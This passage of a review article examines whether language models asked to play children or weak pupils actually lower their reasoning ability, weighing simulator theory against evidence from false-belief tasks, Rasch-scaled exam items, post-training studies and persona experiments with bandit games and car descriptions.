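# Whether language models can simulate less able people by lowering their own cognitive abilities

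## Personas, and what it means for a model to lower an ability

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text and generates text in reply to a user. Users can ask it to answer as somebody else, such as a four-year-old, a pupil who struggles with arithmetic, or an adult with no specialist knowledge. Teachers in training already practise on simulated pupils, developers of tutoring software try out their products on them, and test designers use them to pilot questions before real children see any. These uses assume that the model answers at the level of the person it imitates, even when it could solve much harder problems. Some researchers think a model takes on the limits of the character it plays, while others think it keeps its own competence.

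### How a model comes to play a character

Developers first train a model to predict how a text continues. Given the opening of a news article or a forum thread, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. A model with only this training is called a base model, and it continues text rather than following instructions.

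A model needs more than grammar to predict text well. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model needs the procedure for long multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28. To continue a story about a man who secretly wants the job his former colleague is applying for, it must also keep track of what each of them knows and wants. The paper calls the characters a model learns to imitate in this way personas. In this report, the word means the character a user asks a model to speak or act as, which may be a named person or something as general as "an average pupil in grade 4".

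A persona prompt is the text that sets up a character, and it works by changing what is likely to come next. The most likely continuation of "325 − 74 =" on its own is the right answer. If a line above it explains that an eight-year-old who has not yet learned to borrow is doing homework, certain wrong answers should become more likely, provided the training text contained enough such homework or descriptions of it. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) give a small example of this effect in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*. OpenAI's GPT-4 gave the exact answer to a simple arithmetic question when asked directly, but behaved as if it could not when playing a father without a calculator.

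A persona can be set up with instructions or with examples. In *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) wrote three instruction prompts of increasing detail. In the shortest, they told the model that it was an average student of a given grade and asked the question. In a longer one, they added that its reasoning, knowledge and mistakes should fit the grade. In the most detailed, they told the model to first consider whether such a student would get the question right and, if not, to give the wrong answer the student would most likely pick. Milička and colleagues used examples in one part of their experiment with simulated children. They gave the model about a hundred lines of recorded conversation between a real child and an adult, without the child's age, and let it continue the conversation.

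A chat model also plays a character when a user simply asks it a question. Developers could once make a rudimentary assistant from a base model by putting sample conversations before the user's request; Marks and colleagues cite a case that used fourteen. Developers now add post-training, which is further training on dialogues that makes helpful and accurate replies more likely and inaccurate or harmful ones less likely. This produces the default assistant, the helpful character that a chat model plays when nobody has requested another. Marks and colleagues argue that the model is still predicting what a character would say and that post-training has mostly determined which character, though they are unsure how complete this account is. Post-training creates a difficulty for anyone who wants to simulate a struggling pupil, because it rewards correct answers and such a pupil should give wrong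 ones.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, compared the default assistant with 275 roles that they had three openly available models play. They recorded each model's internal activity (the numbers that pass through the network as it writes) and averaged it for each role. The roles differed most along a direction running from ghosts, bards and hermits at one end to consultants, reviewers and evaluators at the other. The default assistant was near the extreme of the consultants' end, and in two of the three models "fool" was among the five roles least like it. One of the models also had a public base version, in which Lu and colleagues found nearly the same directions. Post-training therefore seems to place the assistant within a range of characters that the base model already has.

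This supports the idea that a persona prompt moves the model to a different part of that range, but it leaves the question of ability mostly open. Lu and colleagues sorted replies by whether the model stayed in its role or still presented itself as an AI, and a model can stay in role as a fool while still being able to do arithmetic as well as before.

### Four things "less able" can mean

Suppose a model is asked to solve 325 − 74 as an eight-year-old. The correct answer is 251. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studies a simulated Grade 3 pupil, Raphael, whose written profile states that he does not understand borrowing. He subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column, so he gets 5 − 4 = 1 in the ones and 7 − 2 = 5 in the tens, brings down the 3, and writes 351. Real children often do this too. *Interleaved Learning in Elementary School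 Mathematics* cites a study that traced 30% of calculation errors in three-digit subtraction to this habit.

The easiest thing for a model to change is its language. "I wrote it down and I got 251!" sounds like something a child would say, but the answer is correct, and the model's arithmetic is as good as before.

A model can lower its score without making the mistakes a child would make. Suppose that real eight-year-olds solve half of a set of such problems. A model simulating a child could match that score by getting every second answer wrong, whatever the wrong answers were. Replies of 248 and 351 lower the score equally, although it is hard to see how a child would arrive at 248.

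Making the same mistakes as real people is a stricter demand. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) drew on the subtraction work of thousands of pupils and distinguished slips, which are unintended actions, from bugs, which are small, precise faults in the procedure. A bug predicts both which problems a child will get wrong and the exact wrong answers. Brown and VanLehn accepted a bug only if it generated the child's answers to an entire test. The more common term today is misconception, meaning a stable wrong idea or procedure that produces predictable errors.

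Insisting on a whole test is sensible because different mistakes can lead to the same answer, as they do with 351. *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026), a collection of 101 documented misconceptions written as small programs, includes borrowing a ten correctly but forgetting to reduce the next column. A child who does this also gets 351, because 12 − 7 is 5 and the 3 stays a 3. A second problem, 325 − 30, distinguishes the two mistakes, since Raphael's method gives 315 and the forgetful borrower's gives 395. One childlike error is therefore weak evidence that a model is following any particular child's procedure. Skill at arithmetic also doesn't guarantee that a model can reproduce a specific mistake. Chen and colleagues found that three large models solved 68.5% of problems correctly on average, but when given a description of a misconception and told to apply it, they produced the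 matching wrong answer only 47.5% of the time.

The remaining possibility is that the model does not use what it knows. The answer 351 may come from Raphael's procedure, with the correct result playing no part. Or the model may work out 251, judge that an eight-year-old would miss it, and write 351. In their most detailed prompt, Srivatsa and colleagues come close to requesting the second route. Marks and colleagues, writing for a different purpose, note that when a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may believe it. The sentence is the same either way. A real pupil who writes 351 is like the author who believes it, while a capable model must be like the author who knows better or something in between.

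To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs the answer and also the model's written reasoning, its internal activity, or a conversation long enough for the knowledge to show. In one transcript that Xu and colleagues examined, a teacher asked how many apples would be left if she took 30 from 325, and the simulated pupil correctly answered 295, although that pupil should not have been able to work it out. They call this competence leakage.

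Much of the dispute comes from treating these four achievements as one. Milička and colleagues measured the complexity of the simulated children's language and the share of tasks they got right. They say they are interested in whether models can "conceal their capabilities when asked", which a model could do while using everything it knows. Xu and colleagues checked replies against a profile of what one pupil does and does not understand. A model could do well on the first study's measures and badly on the second's without either result refuting the other.

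### Putting a number on ability

To say whether a simulated pupil scores at the right level, researchers need a scale on which pupils and models both have a place. Srivatsa and colleagues use the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing that gives the chance of a correct answer from two numbers:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. On a question of difficulty 0, a test-taker of ability −1 has a chance of about 27%, and one of ability 2 has a chance of about 88%.

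The question difficulties are calculated from real pupils' answers. If a share p of pupils answers a question correctly, its difficulty is roughly the natural logarithm of (1 − p)/p, so a question that 73% get right has a difficulty of about −1. Srivatsa and colleagues took these shares from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a large US testing programme, for 489 multiple-choice questions in mathematics and reading. They then treated each language model as another examinee and estimated its ability from the questions it got right and wrong.

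Converting an ability into a percentile also requires assuming that the abilities of pupils in a grade follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The percentile is the share of the area under the curve that lies below that ability.

| Ability | Percentile among pupils | Chance on an easy question (difficulty −2) | On a middling one (0) | On a hard one (2) |
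|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16th | 73% | 27% | 5% |
| 0 | 50th | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| 2 | 98th | 98% | 88% | 50% |

To play an average pupil, a model that normally performs at ability 2 must lower its ability by two units. The table shows that its accuracy should then fall only a little on easy questions but a great deal on medium and hard ones. Random errors spread evenly over the test would produce the wrong pattern of mistakes, even if the total score were right.

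Percentiles can hide differences at the top of the scale. Abilities of 2 and 3 correspond to the 98th and 99.9th percentiles, which look almost the same, but the chance of getting a question of medium difficulty wrong falls from 12% to 5%. An ability of zero also means something different in each grade, because the data cover only pupils answering questions set for their own grade. And the formula uses only whether an answer is right or wrong, so it can't distinguish a wrong answer of 351 from a wrong answer of 248.

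### Which models the early evidence concerns

Milička and colleagues ran their experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Unlike the original GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 as a base model, both had been through post-training and had a default assistant persona to depart from. The difference matters because a model can only lower an ability that it has. The experiment used false-belief tasks, which test whether a child understands that someone else can believe something untrue. Milička and colleagues cite an earlier study that gave models such tasks without any persona. Two older OpenAI models, Davinci-001 and Davinci-002, solved 10% of them, GPT-3.5-turbo solved 35% and GPT-4 solved 90%. If a model fails a task without a persona, failing it as a three-year-old doesn't show that it is lowering its ability. To show that, one has to compare the same model's results under different personas.

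GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 are now far behind newer models. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single index, on which the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 113 and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores 162. The gap between GPT-4 and Fable 5 is nearly three times the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and developers have released more models since. The early work has also become difficult to repeat. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* said that versions of both models would stop taking requests on 23 October 2026, and by November they were no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns.

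Results from 2023 may not apply to stronger models, which have to lower their abilities further to play a child. Changes in post-training may be another reason. Anthropic notes that models learn to simulate personas in the first phase of training, and worries that longer and more intensive post-training could make later models less persona-like.

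## The view that a model plays the whole character, limits included

Calling a model more or less "persona-like" assumes what proponents call simulator theory, which holds that a language model is a machine for simulating characters, and that knowledge and ability belong to the characters. The theory goes back to a pseudonymous blog post from September 2022. If the theory is right, a good persona prompt for a four-year-old should produce a four-year-old's understanding as well as vocabulary.

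### The simulator and its characters

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) gave the theory an academic form in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. In their terms, the simulator is the model together with the software that picks each next word, and simulacra are the characters that appear when it runs. They compare a model to an actor playing a part, but they prefer the comparison with improvised theatre because a model has not studied one part in advance. It has only the text so far, and every character that fits this text remains possible.

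Twenty Questions illustrates the difference. A user asks a chat model to think of an object and tries to find it with yes-or-no questions. The model doesn't settle on an object at the start. If the user gives up, asks for the answer, and then regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier replies equally well. A persona prompt should work the same way. "A four-year-old" fits many children, only some of whom understand false beliefs, and each reply narrows the range. Running the same prompt many times is then a little like testing many children.

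Milička and colleagues argue that what people call a model's capabilities are those of the persona it is simulating at that moment. On their reading, when GPT-4 plays a father without a calculator, he fails at arithmetic because a real father in his position would fail too. The example comes from a single conversation in October 2023, with the missing calculator explicitly stated in the prompt. The researchers wanted to know whether models could also simulate subtler inabilities.

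The theory sets an upper limit on a character's abilities but no lower limit. Shanahan and colleagues write that the simulator's capacity is at least the sum of the capacities of all the characters it can produce. Milička and colleagues give the example of Ada-002, an older OpenAI model that imitated mathematics teachers quite well but could do basic arithmetic only up to a certain point. Characters can also lack abilities that the real person has. Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, notes that models process text in chunks of several letters, so their characters struggle to count letters. A simulated proofreader might have this problem as much as a simulated child.

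Shanahan and colleagues go further and say that a model has no authentic voice of its own, only roles. The default assistant is then one more character, and its correct answer of 251 to 325 − 74 is no more the model's "real" answer than a simulated pupil's 351. Researchers who think the model still has the assistant's ability when it plays somebody else reject this view.

People who hold this view don't always describe models in terms that fit it. In *Advanced AI can mimic human development stages, study finds*, the journalist Eric Dolan (2024) quotes Anna Marklová, the second author of the study with simulated children, as saying that models are "capable of feigning lower intelligence than they possess". Feigning requires someone who knows more than they show. Milička later withdrew a similar implication in the title of their joint paper, which describes models as downplaying their abilities.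 He called it a "semantic shortcut" and proposed saying instead that models "can be instantiated to simulate entities with various cognitive abilities".

The theory also has to explain how a character can say something false. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. Asked for the current champions, it names France, who won in 2018. The researchers describe this answer as playing a helpful, knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018. The character and the network both lack the fact that Argentina won. A simulated three-year-old is a harder case, because the network has learned how the problem works and the character has not. The World Cup example therefore doesn't support the claim that a model can avoid using something it has learned.

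Shanahan and colleagues suggest a way to tell different kinds of falsehood apart. If a model is making things up, its answers will vary widely when regenerated, whereas false information stored in the network will produce nearly the same answer each time. A model playing a deceiver may also give stable answers, but these should change with the listener, since a dishonest car dealer lies to each buyer only about what that buyer doesn't know. A researcher could apply the same method to a simulated child by repeating the question and then asking it in another setting, since a child who truly doesn't understand should keep failing.

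The theory is difficult to test for two reasons. First, Milička holds that "large language models cannot do this" means only that researchers have failed to find a character who can. When a simulated toddler solves an adult's problem, a defender can likewise say that researchers have not yet found the right prompt. A test therefore needs a prediction, made in advance, that rules out this reply. Second, the theory's scope is uncertain. Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models. They say it is unclear how reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, affects their account, and they allow that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down. Both models that Milička and colleagues tested had gone through such training.

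### Simulated children aged one to six

Milička and colleagues start from two possibilities. Models might use their full ability for every persona, whatever the context, or they might simulate personas together with their imperfections. Their central thesis is fairly modest, that *some* starting texts will produce personas who differ in language and understanding in the way real people do. One successful type of prompt would confirm it, even if several others failed.

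They chose children because a child's abilities change quickly with age and psychologists have documented the changes in detail. They tested theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people know, believe and want. In each trial a model wrote the child's side of a conversation in English with a mother or father. The parent's lines came from a fixed script, and the model answered them one at a time, so it had spoken as the child five or six times before the decisive question came.

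In the change-of-location task, the parent uses puppets to act out a story about the child's friend Maxi. Maxi puts his chocolate in the cupboard and leaves for the playground. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a drawer. Maxi comes back and wants it, and the parent asks where he will look. The right answer is the cupboard, because Maxi did not see his mother move it. Three-year-olds often name the drawer, where the chocolate is.

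In the unexpected-content task, a parent shows a child a closed candy box and asks what is inside. The child guesses candy, and the parent opens the box to reveal pencils, so the child has just held a false belief about the box. The parent then closes it, says that the child's twin sister will see it next, and asks what she will think is inside. A child who understands that the sister has not looked inside will answer candy, and a child who doesn't will answer pencils.

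The researchers introduced the child in three ways.

- The plain prompt consisted of one line, which announced a transcript of a conversation between a child of a given age and a parent.
- The expert prompt first told the model that it was an expert in child development and asked it to explain theory of mind and how this changes with age. The model then had to use its own explanation to continue the conversation. Milička describes the result as an expert who simulates a child, who in turn simulates the mind of a friend.
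- The transcript prompt gave the model a real conversation to continue, from CHILDES, a large archive of recorded child speech. The model had to infer the child's age from how the child talked.

The researchers selected ten transcripts for each age. Those for age one came from eighteen-month-olds, because transcripts of younger children were scarce and contained hardly any speech by the child.

The 1,296 conversations consist of 576 with the plain and expert prompts and 720 with the transcript prompt. Both sets covered six ages, two tasks, two models and three temperatures (0, 0.5 and 0.9). Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely word. With the plain and expert prompts, the researchers also varied the gender of the child and of the parent, which gives four pairings. With the transcript prompt, they used ten transcripts instead.

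A coder sorted the child's first reply to the decisive question into one of four groups. "Cupboard" or "candy" counted as mastery of theory of mind, and "drawer" or "pencils" as failure. The third group was for replies that gave no answer, such as "I don't know!", and the fourth was for everything else, such as "in the kitchen" or "stickers". A second coder independently sorted 30% of the replies. The two agreed on 95% of these, with a kappa of 0.88 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and its maximum is 1).

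The researchers measured the complexity of the child's language by the number of letters in the replies and by an estimate of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description from which a text can be rebuilt. Kolmogorov complexity can't be calculated exactly, so they compressed the replies with a standard method and measured the compressed length. "Choco choco choco choco" compresses better than a sentence of the same length made of different words, because it repeats itself. Neither measure takes account of grammar.

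### How the answers changed with age

Older simulated children generally gave more correct answers and used more complex language. Both models answered most questions correctly even when simulating six-year-olds. The model, the prompt and the task all made a difference, and the effect of each depended on the others. Temperature and the genders of parent and child made no consistent difference. Milička and colleagues show the rates of correct answers in charts but don't give percentages in the text.

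| Prompt | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Among its most faithful results | Less childlike than with the expert prompt |
| Expert | Correct answers do not follow the expected rise with age | Its most faithful results |
| Transcript | Among its most faithful results | Too many correct answers for the age |

GPT-4's results on the change-of-location task are the most awkward for simulator theory. GPT-4 often answered correctly even when simulating a one-year-old, while GPT-3.5-turbo gave more correct answers as the simulated age increased. Milička and colleagues call GPT-4's behavior hyper-accuracy, a term from an earlier study of simulated participants, which means that a simulated person answers correctly more often than the real people it represents.

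The paper's two descriptions of the transcript prompt seem to contradict each other. According to the abstract, hyper-accuracy was most notable under this prompt, but according to the results section, priming with transcripts was the most effective way to simulate a particular age group. The conclusion resolves this by treating the models separately. GPT-3.5-turbo was most faithful with the plain and transcript prompts, and GPT-4 with the expert prompt. The praise in the results section therefore applies to GPT-3.5-turbo, and the warning in the abstract applies to GPT-4.

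Under simulator theory, a transcript seems the most natural way to evoke a character, because the model sees a real child's speech and only has to continue it. The transcript prompt produced the simplest language of the three, but with GPT-4 it also made the simulated child too good at the task. This is probably because a hundred lines of ordinary family talk reveal a lot about a child's vocabulary and sentence length but very little about whether the child understands false beliefs. The expert prompt states this information directly. GPT-3.5-turbo could also explain theory of mind, but it seems to have had trouble using the explanation to answer as a child would.

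The language results also need qualification. Complexity rose clearly between ages one and two and then levelled off, and the rise was flatter in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5-turbo. Real children's language keeps developing well beyond two. According to figures that Milička and colleagues cite, children's utterances grow from between one and two morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words) at age one to about four at age four. Letter counts and morphemes per utterance are different measures, so the two curves cannot be compared directly, but a plateau after age two fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that language increased gradually, as in real children.

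Some replies are strikingly childlike. With the plain prompt, a simulated one-year-old answered the question about Maxi with "Cup-cup! Choco!", repeating a syllable as toddlers do. Milička and colleagues rightly quote this as evidence that the model can imitate early speech. But the cupboard is also the correct answer, which many real three-year-olds miss, so in this reply the model imitated a toddler's speech without the limits of a toddler's understanding.

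### What the accuracy rates measure

The rise with age does count against the idea that a model puts its full ability into every persona. The same model read the same script and answered differently depending on the child it was playing. It could solve the task when playing six-year-olds, so inability doesn't explain its wrong answers when playing younger children. The study has no condition without a child persona, but in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 false-belief tasks without one, in fifteen separate sessions each. Both models got almost everything right.

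It is much less certain how closely the simulated children match real ones, partly because the accuracy rate covers only replies that count as mastering or failing the task. Milička and colleagues excluded other replies because a child who expects the sister to think of stickers, for example, has probably lost track of the conversation rather than misjudged her beliefs. If six of twelve simulated one-year-olds babble, five correctly say "cupboard" and one says "drawer", the accuracy rate is five out of six, or 83%, although only 42% of the twelve gave the right answer.

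Leaving out irrelevant replies affects the most awkward result, GPT-4's hyper-accuracy at age one. GPT-4 gave very few irrelevant replies except as a one-year-old, when one would expect babbling. The calculation therefore removes some of its most childlike replies and keeps those that answered the question. GPT-4 was hyper-accurate in the replies that remain, but the rate makes the simulation look worse than it was. GPT-3.5-turbo gave irrelevant replies more often, so its rate describes a smaller and less representative share of the conversations.

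Studies of real children also exclude some participants, but they use separate control questions to check who has followed the story. *Procedural Metacognition and False Belief Understanding in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children*, for instance, excluded eleven children who could not answer such questions. The scripts for the simulated children had no control questions. Asking where the chocolate is now would have separated a child who had lost track of the story from one who had followed it but misjudged what Maxi believed.

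Milička and colleagues compared the models with the general pattern in earlier research on children and tested no children themselves. Published results differ widely, so a broad range of scores could fit that pattern. In *Procedural Metacognition*, three-year-olds answered 35% of the false-belief questions correctly, four-year-olds 56% and five-year-olds 75%. In *Processing False Beliefs in Preschool Children and Adults*, 9% of three-year-olds passed, as did 41% of four-year-olds and 65% of five-year-olds. The closest match to the candy box is the task in *False belief understanding and "cool" inhibitory control in 3-and 4-years-old Italian children*, which used a brand of sweets that the children knew. Asked what another person would believe, 19% of three-year-olds and 38% of four-year-olds answered correctly. A simulated four-year-old who was right 50% of the time would be close to the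 children in one of these studies and well above those in another.

Three-year-olds did badly in all three studies, and most five-year-olds succeeded in the two that included them. A child who picked at random between the cupboard and the drawer would be right half the time, so a faithful simulation of a three-year-old has to do worse than guessing. This makes the task a better test than most, because a model that merely became unreliable would score near 50%. Children aged one and two can't take part in a spoken test of this kind, so there is hardly any data to compare a model with, and the "developmental curve" at those ages is an extrapolation.

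The large total is also divided into small groups. A single point on the curve, such as GPT-4 playing a three-year-old with the plain prompt on the chocolate task, is based on twelve conversations. The exact 95% confidence interval would run from 21% to 79% if six of the twelve answers were correct, and from 74% to 100% if all twelve were. The transcript prompt gives thirty conversations per point, but these come from only ten transcripts, each used at three temperatures. The general rise with age is much more reliable than any single point because it draws on many of them. Milička and colleagues varied the conditions widely instead of repeating the same ones, which suits their question about whether *some* prompt works but means the study can't show how stable an individual simulated child's answer is.

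### Playing a child or recalling a textbook

Both tasks are classics of developmental psychology. Milička and colleagues chose well-known scenarios so they could compare the personas with published findings, and they think it plausible that the training data contained these scenarios. False beliefs are also common in fiction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes fairy tales and novels as large training sets for theory of mind, and points out that the plot of Little Red Riding Hood depends on a false belief, since the girl doesn't know that the wolf has taken her grandmother's place in the bed.

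Familiarity with the task could affect the results in opposite ways. A model that remembers the published answer to the Maxi story, the cupboard, might give it whatever age it is playing, which would raise the scores of the youngest personas. But textbooks that describe the task also state the age at which children begin to pass it. A model could use that age to produce a realistic curve of scores by age without simulating anything else about a three-year-old's mind.

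Remembering the exact wording clearly doesn't fully explain the correct answers. Strachan and colleagues wrote new stories with the same logic but different content, and the models solved nearly all of these too. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a study by Kosinski in which a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

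Models have more trouble when a familiar test is slightly altered. The overview also describes an experiment by Ullman, who took a familiar story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and made the bag transparent, so that the person who finds it can see the popcorn and has no false belief. GPT-3.5, which solved the original, often answered as though the bag were still opaque. Strachan and colleagues confirmed that GPT models do badly on such variants. But they also tested 757 people, who failed on half of the variants, so such a failure doesn't prove that a model lacks theory of mind.

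Altered stories would be especially useful for testing a simulated child. Suppose Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate. His belief is then true, and the right answer is the drawer. A real three-year-old who always names the chocolate's actual location would get this version right and the original wrong. *Processing False Beliefs* found roughly this pattern, with 77% of three-year-olds passing when the character's belief was true and 9% when it was false. A model that has merely learned that three-year-olds fail such tasks might fail both versions. Simulator theory predicts that a simulated child will show the same pattern as real children, but the 1,296 conversations contain only false beliefs, so they cannot test this prediction.

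One of the expert-prompt conversations gives a rare view of how a model arrived at its answer. The simulated two-year-old correctly says that Maxi will look in the cupboard. In a bracketed note, the model explains that a child of about two may not yet understand that other people have different beliefs, and would therefore expect Maxi to look where the chocolate "was last left", which it takes to be the cupboard. The theory is sound, but the model gets the story wrong. The chocolate was last in the drawer, so a two-year-old would mistakenly expect Maxi to look there.

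Milička and colleagues report that models often added such notes with the expert prompt, and that they failed to apply their own correct explanations of theory of mind when arguing for an answer. The coding rules count "cupboard" as mastery, so the model's slip made the child succeed when the answer was meant to show failure. Some of the excess accuracy may therefore come from badly executed mistakes rather than from an ability that the model cannot suppress. High agreement between the coders would not reveal this problem, since both would read "cupboard" and record a success.

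The expert prompt, which instructs the model to recall what children of each age understand and to write a child to match, gave the most faithful results with GPT-4. Milička and colleagues say that the personas in these conversations are experts simulating children rather than children. An expert uses their full ability to work out the child's answer. The best evidence from GPT-4 thus shows that it can select a suitable answer for a child, but leaves open whether it can play a child who could not work out the adult's answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* also argues that similar scores in children and models on ordinary tests are no evidence that the underlying computations are similar.

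A defender of simulator theory can reply that this asks too much. Every character in a novel comes from an author who knows more than the character does, and the theory is about how characters behave, regardless of what happens in the network. This is a fair reading of the paper's central thesis, which only requires personas to differ as real people do. But the defender then gives up the stronger claim that nobody behind the character knows better. The weaker claim may be enough for some purposes, such as estimating how many children will pass a familiar task. It gives less reason to trust the simulation on a task for which no textbook records what children say.

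### Whether post-training explains GPT-4's excess

Milička and colleagues suspect that post-training caused GPT-4's hyper-accuracy. In her comments to Dolan, Marklová attributed the adult-like answers of very young personas to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its replies. She added that the role of helpful assistant seems to restrict the variety of answers a user can get. Milička and colleagues therefore recommend base models, and regret that OpenAI offered none for GPT-4. This explanation defends the theory by limiting it to base models, which it originally described. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5-turbo can't confirm the explanation, however, because the two models differ in size and architecture as well as in post-training.

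A cleaner test compares base models with post-trained versions of themselves. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) did this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using three families of openly available models and transcripts from psychological experiments with 208,021 participants. They measured how much probability each model gave to the responses people actually made. The base model predicted people better in almost every direct comparison. On average, models trained to follow instructions did worse than their base versions by 0.11 standard deviations, and models trained to reason step by step did worse by 0.14. These effects are small, but in the Qwen family the gap between base and instruction-following versions grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

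The gap was largest in experiments on reasoning and language processing, the fields closest to what the simulated children had to do. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models capture human shortcuts and biases in reasoning, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. They also found that a loss of variety in post-trained models' answers could not be the only cause of the gap. This supports Marklová's explanation, although none of the experiments asked a model to play a toddler.

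Another result from the same study fits simulator theory less well. Binz and colleagues placed a short interview before each transcript, in which the participant stated details such as age, gender, nationality and education. If a model adapts its abilities to the character, these details should help it predict the responses. They made almost no difference, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. The same was true of base models, where the theory should hold best, and of developmental experiments analysed separately, in which age is known to matter.

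However, this result concerns individuals and is compatible with simulator theory. If about 40% of four-year-olds pass a task, knowing that a child is four does little to help predict whether that child will pass. The transcripts also contained whole experimental sessions, so the model may already have been able to infer most of what the age would have added from a participant's earlier responses. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies obtained human-like results for whole populations by describing the participants. Milička and colleagues likewise compared groups of simulated children.

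*Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct successor to the study with simulated children, with mixed results. Shen and colleagues built ten interactive tests modelled on a standard intelligence test for children and told recent models to act as children and adolescents between six and sixteen. When simply told to act a certain age, most models still aimed for correct answers, and their scores rose weakly or irregularly with the age they were playing. Language was relatively easy to adjust, but working memory, visual reasoning and speed were difficult, which Shen and colleagues attribute to current models' lack of human-like limits on memory, attention and visual processing.

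The contrast with the false-belief tasks may come from differences in the training text. Psychologists have often described how three-year-olds wrongly predict where Maxi will look for his chocolate, and a model can reproduce the mistake from those descriptions. Much less has been written about how a seven-year-old loses the sixth digit in a sequence, and a model that still has all six digits in its context has to select one to leave out.

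## Other early experiments in which a persona changed performance

Other researchers had given models personas and measured their performance before Milička and colleagues did. The experiments in this section cover decisions, exam answers and general knowledge as well as children's reasoning. Most used models from 2022 and 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but they are still relevant for what their designs could detect.

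### Slot machines and cars

For *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (2023), Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues had models impersonate people of different ages while playing a gambling game called the two-armed bandit. The player has ten turns, each on one of two slot machines. A machine's payouts vary around a fixed average that the player doesn't know. On every turn the player can exploit, by choosing the machine that has paid better so far, or explore, by trying the other one in case it is better.

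The researchers described the game in text to Vicuna-13B, a small openly available model. In one example, machine 1 had paid −3.5 and −2.7, and machine 2 had paid seven amounts between 1.4 and 5.9. The researchers then asked which machine the model would choose if it were a four-year-old, and the model answered "1" or "2". For each age, Vicuna played 2,000 games with each of six prompt wordings.

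Older personas earned more between the ages of 2 and 20, but age had no significant effect between 20 and 60. In a regression on the rewards, age had a coefficient of 0.17 in the younger range, compared with 0.63 for the number of turns already played. Each answer was a single digit, so the persona changed the model's decisions, not just how childish its language was.

A young persona could earn less because it plays like a child or because it plays carelessly. Salewski and colleagues looked at this with a standard formula for such games:

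P(machine 1) = Φ(β₁V + β₂U)

V is how much better machine 1 looks than machine 2 from the payouts so far, U is how much less the player knows about machine 1 than about machine 2, and Φ converts the sum into a probability. A player with a large β₁ tends to exploit the machine that looks better, and one with a large β₂ tends to explore the less familiar machine. As the persona aged from 2 to 20, β₁ rose slightly (coefficient 0.04) and β₂ fell slightly (−0.03). Psychologists have likewise found that children explore more than adults.

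Carelessness would push both weights towards zero. It could therefore explain why the younger personas' choices depended less on payouts, but it would explain their greater exploration only if Vicuna tended to avoid the less familiar machine. The exploration result is better evidence of childlike play than the lower earnings, though the effect is very small. Salewski and colleagues compared this result with published findings, not with children playing the same game. A two-year-old couldn't play this version because it requires comparing lists of decimals.

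Their other task with ages produced a much larger effect. They asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) to describe a model of car in 45 words, as a person of a given age would, and then removed the car's name from the reply. An image classifier, which finds the text that best fits a photograph, used these descriptions to identify 196 car models. It was right about 4% of the time with the two-year-old's descriptions and 54.9% with the 20-year-old's. Guessing would be right about 0.5% of the time.

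Vocabulary may explain much of this gap. The two-year-old persona called a Hummer "a big car that goes vroom vroom" and said it was fun to ride in, while the 20-year-old called it a large, military-style SUV. A photograph doesn't show the noise a car makes or how much fun it is, so a description can be accurate and still be useless to the classifier. The older personas may also have had unintended help, because the 13-year-old's description of the Hummer still contained the maker and year given in the question.

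The youngest persona also seems to know too much for its age. The question named an "AM General Hummer SUV 2000", which would mean nothing to most two-year-olds, yet the persona knew that the car was big and could drive over rocks. Salewski and colleagues concluded that the model varied both its vocabulary and its general knowledge with age. To confirm that it varied its general knowledge, they would have needed a question that a persona could answer without describing anything, such as which of two photographs shows the car.

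### Exam questions and the wording of the prompt

Salewski and colleagues tested expert personas on multiple-choice exams. The language model Vicuna answered questions from MMLU, a collection of 57 exams that range from elementary school to professional level. On a computer science question, for instance, it might play an expert in computer science, in another science, or in an unrelated field such as history. In all four broad subject areas, Vicuna did best as the matching expert and worst as an expert from an unrelated field.

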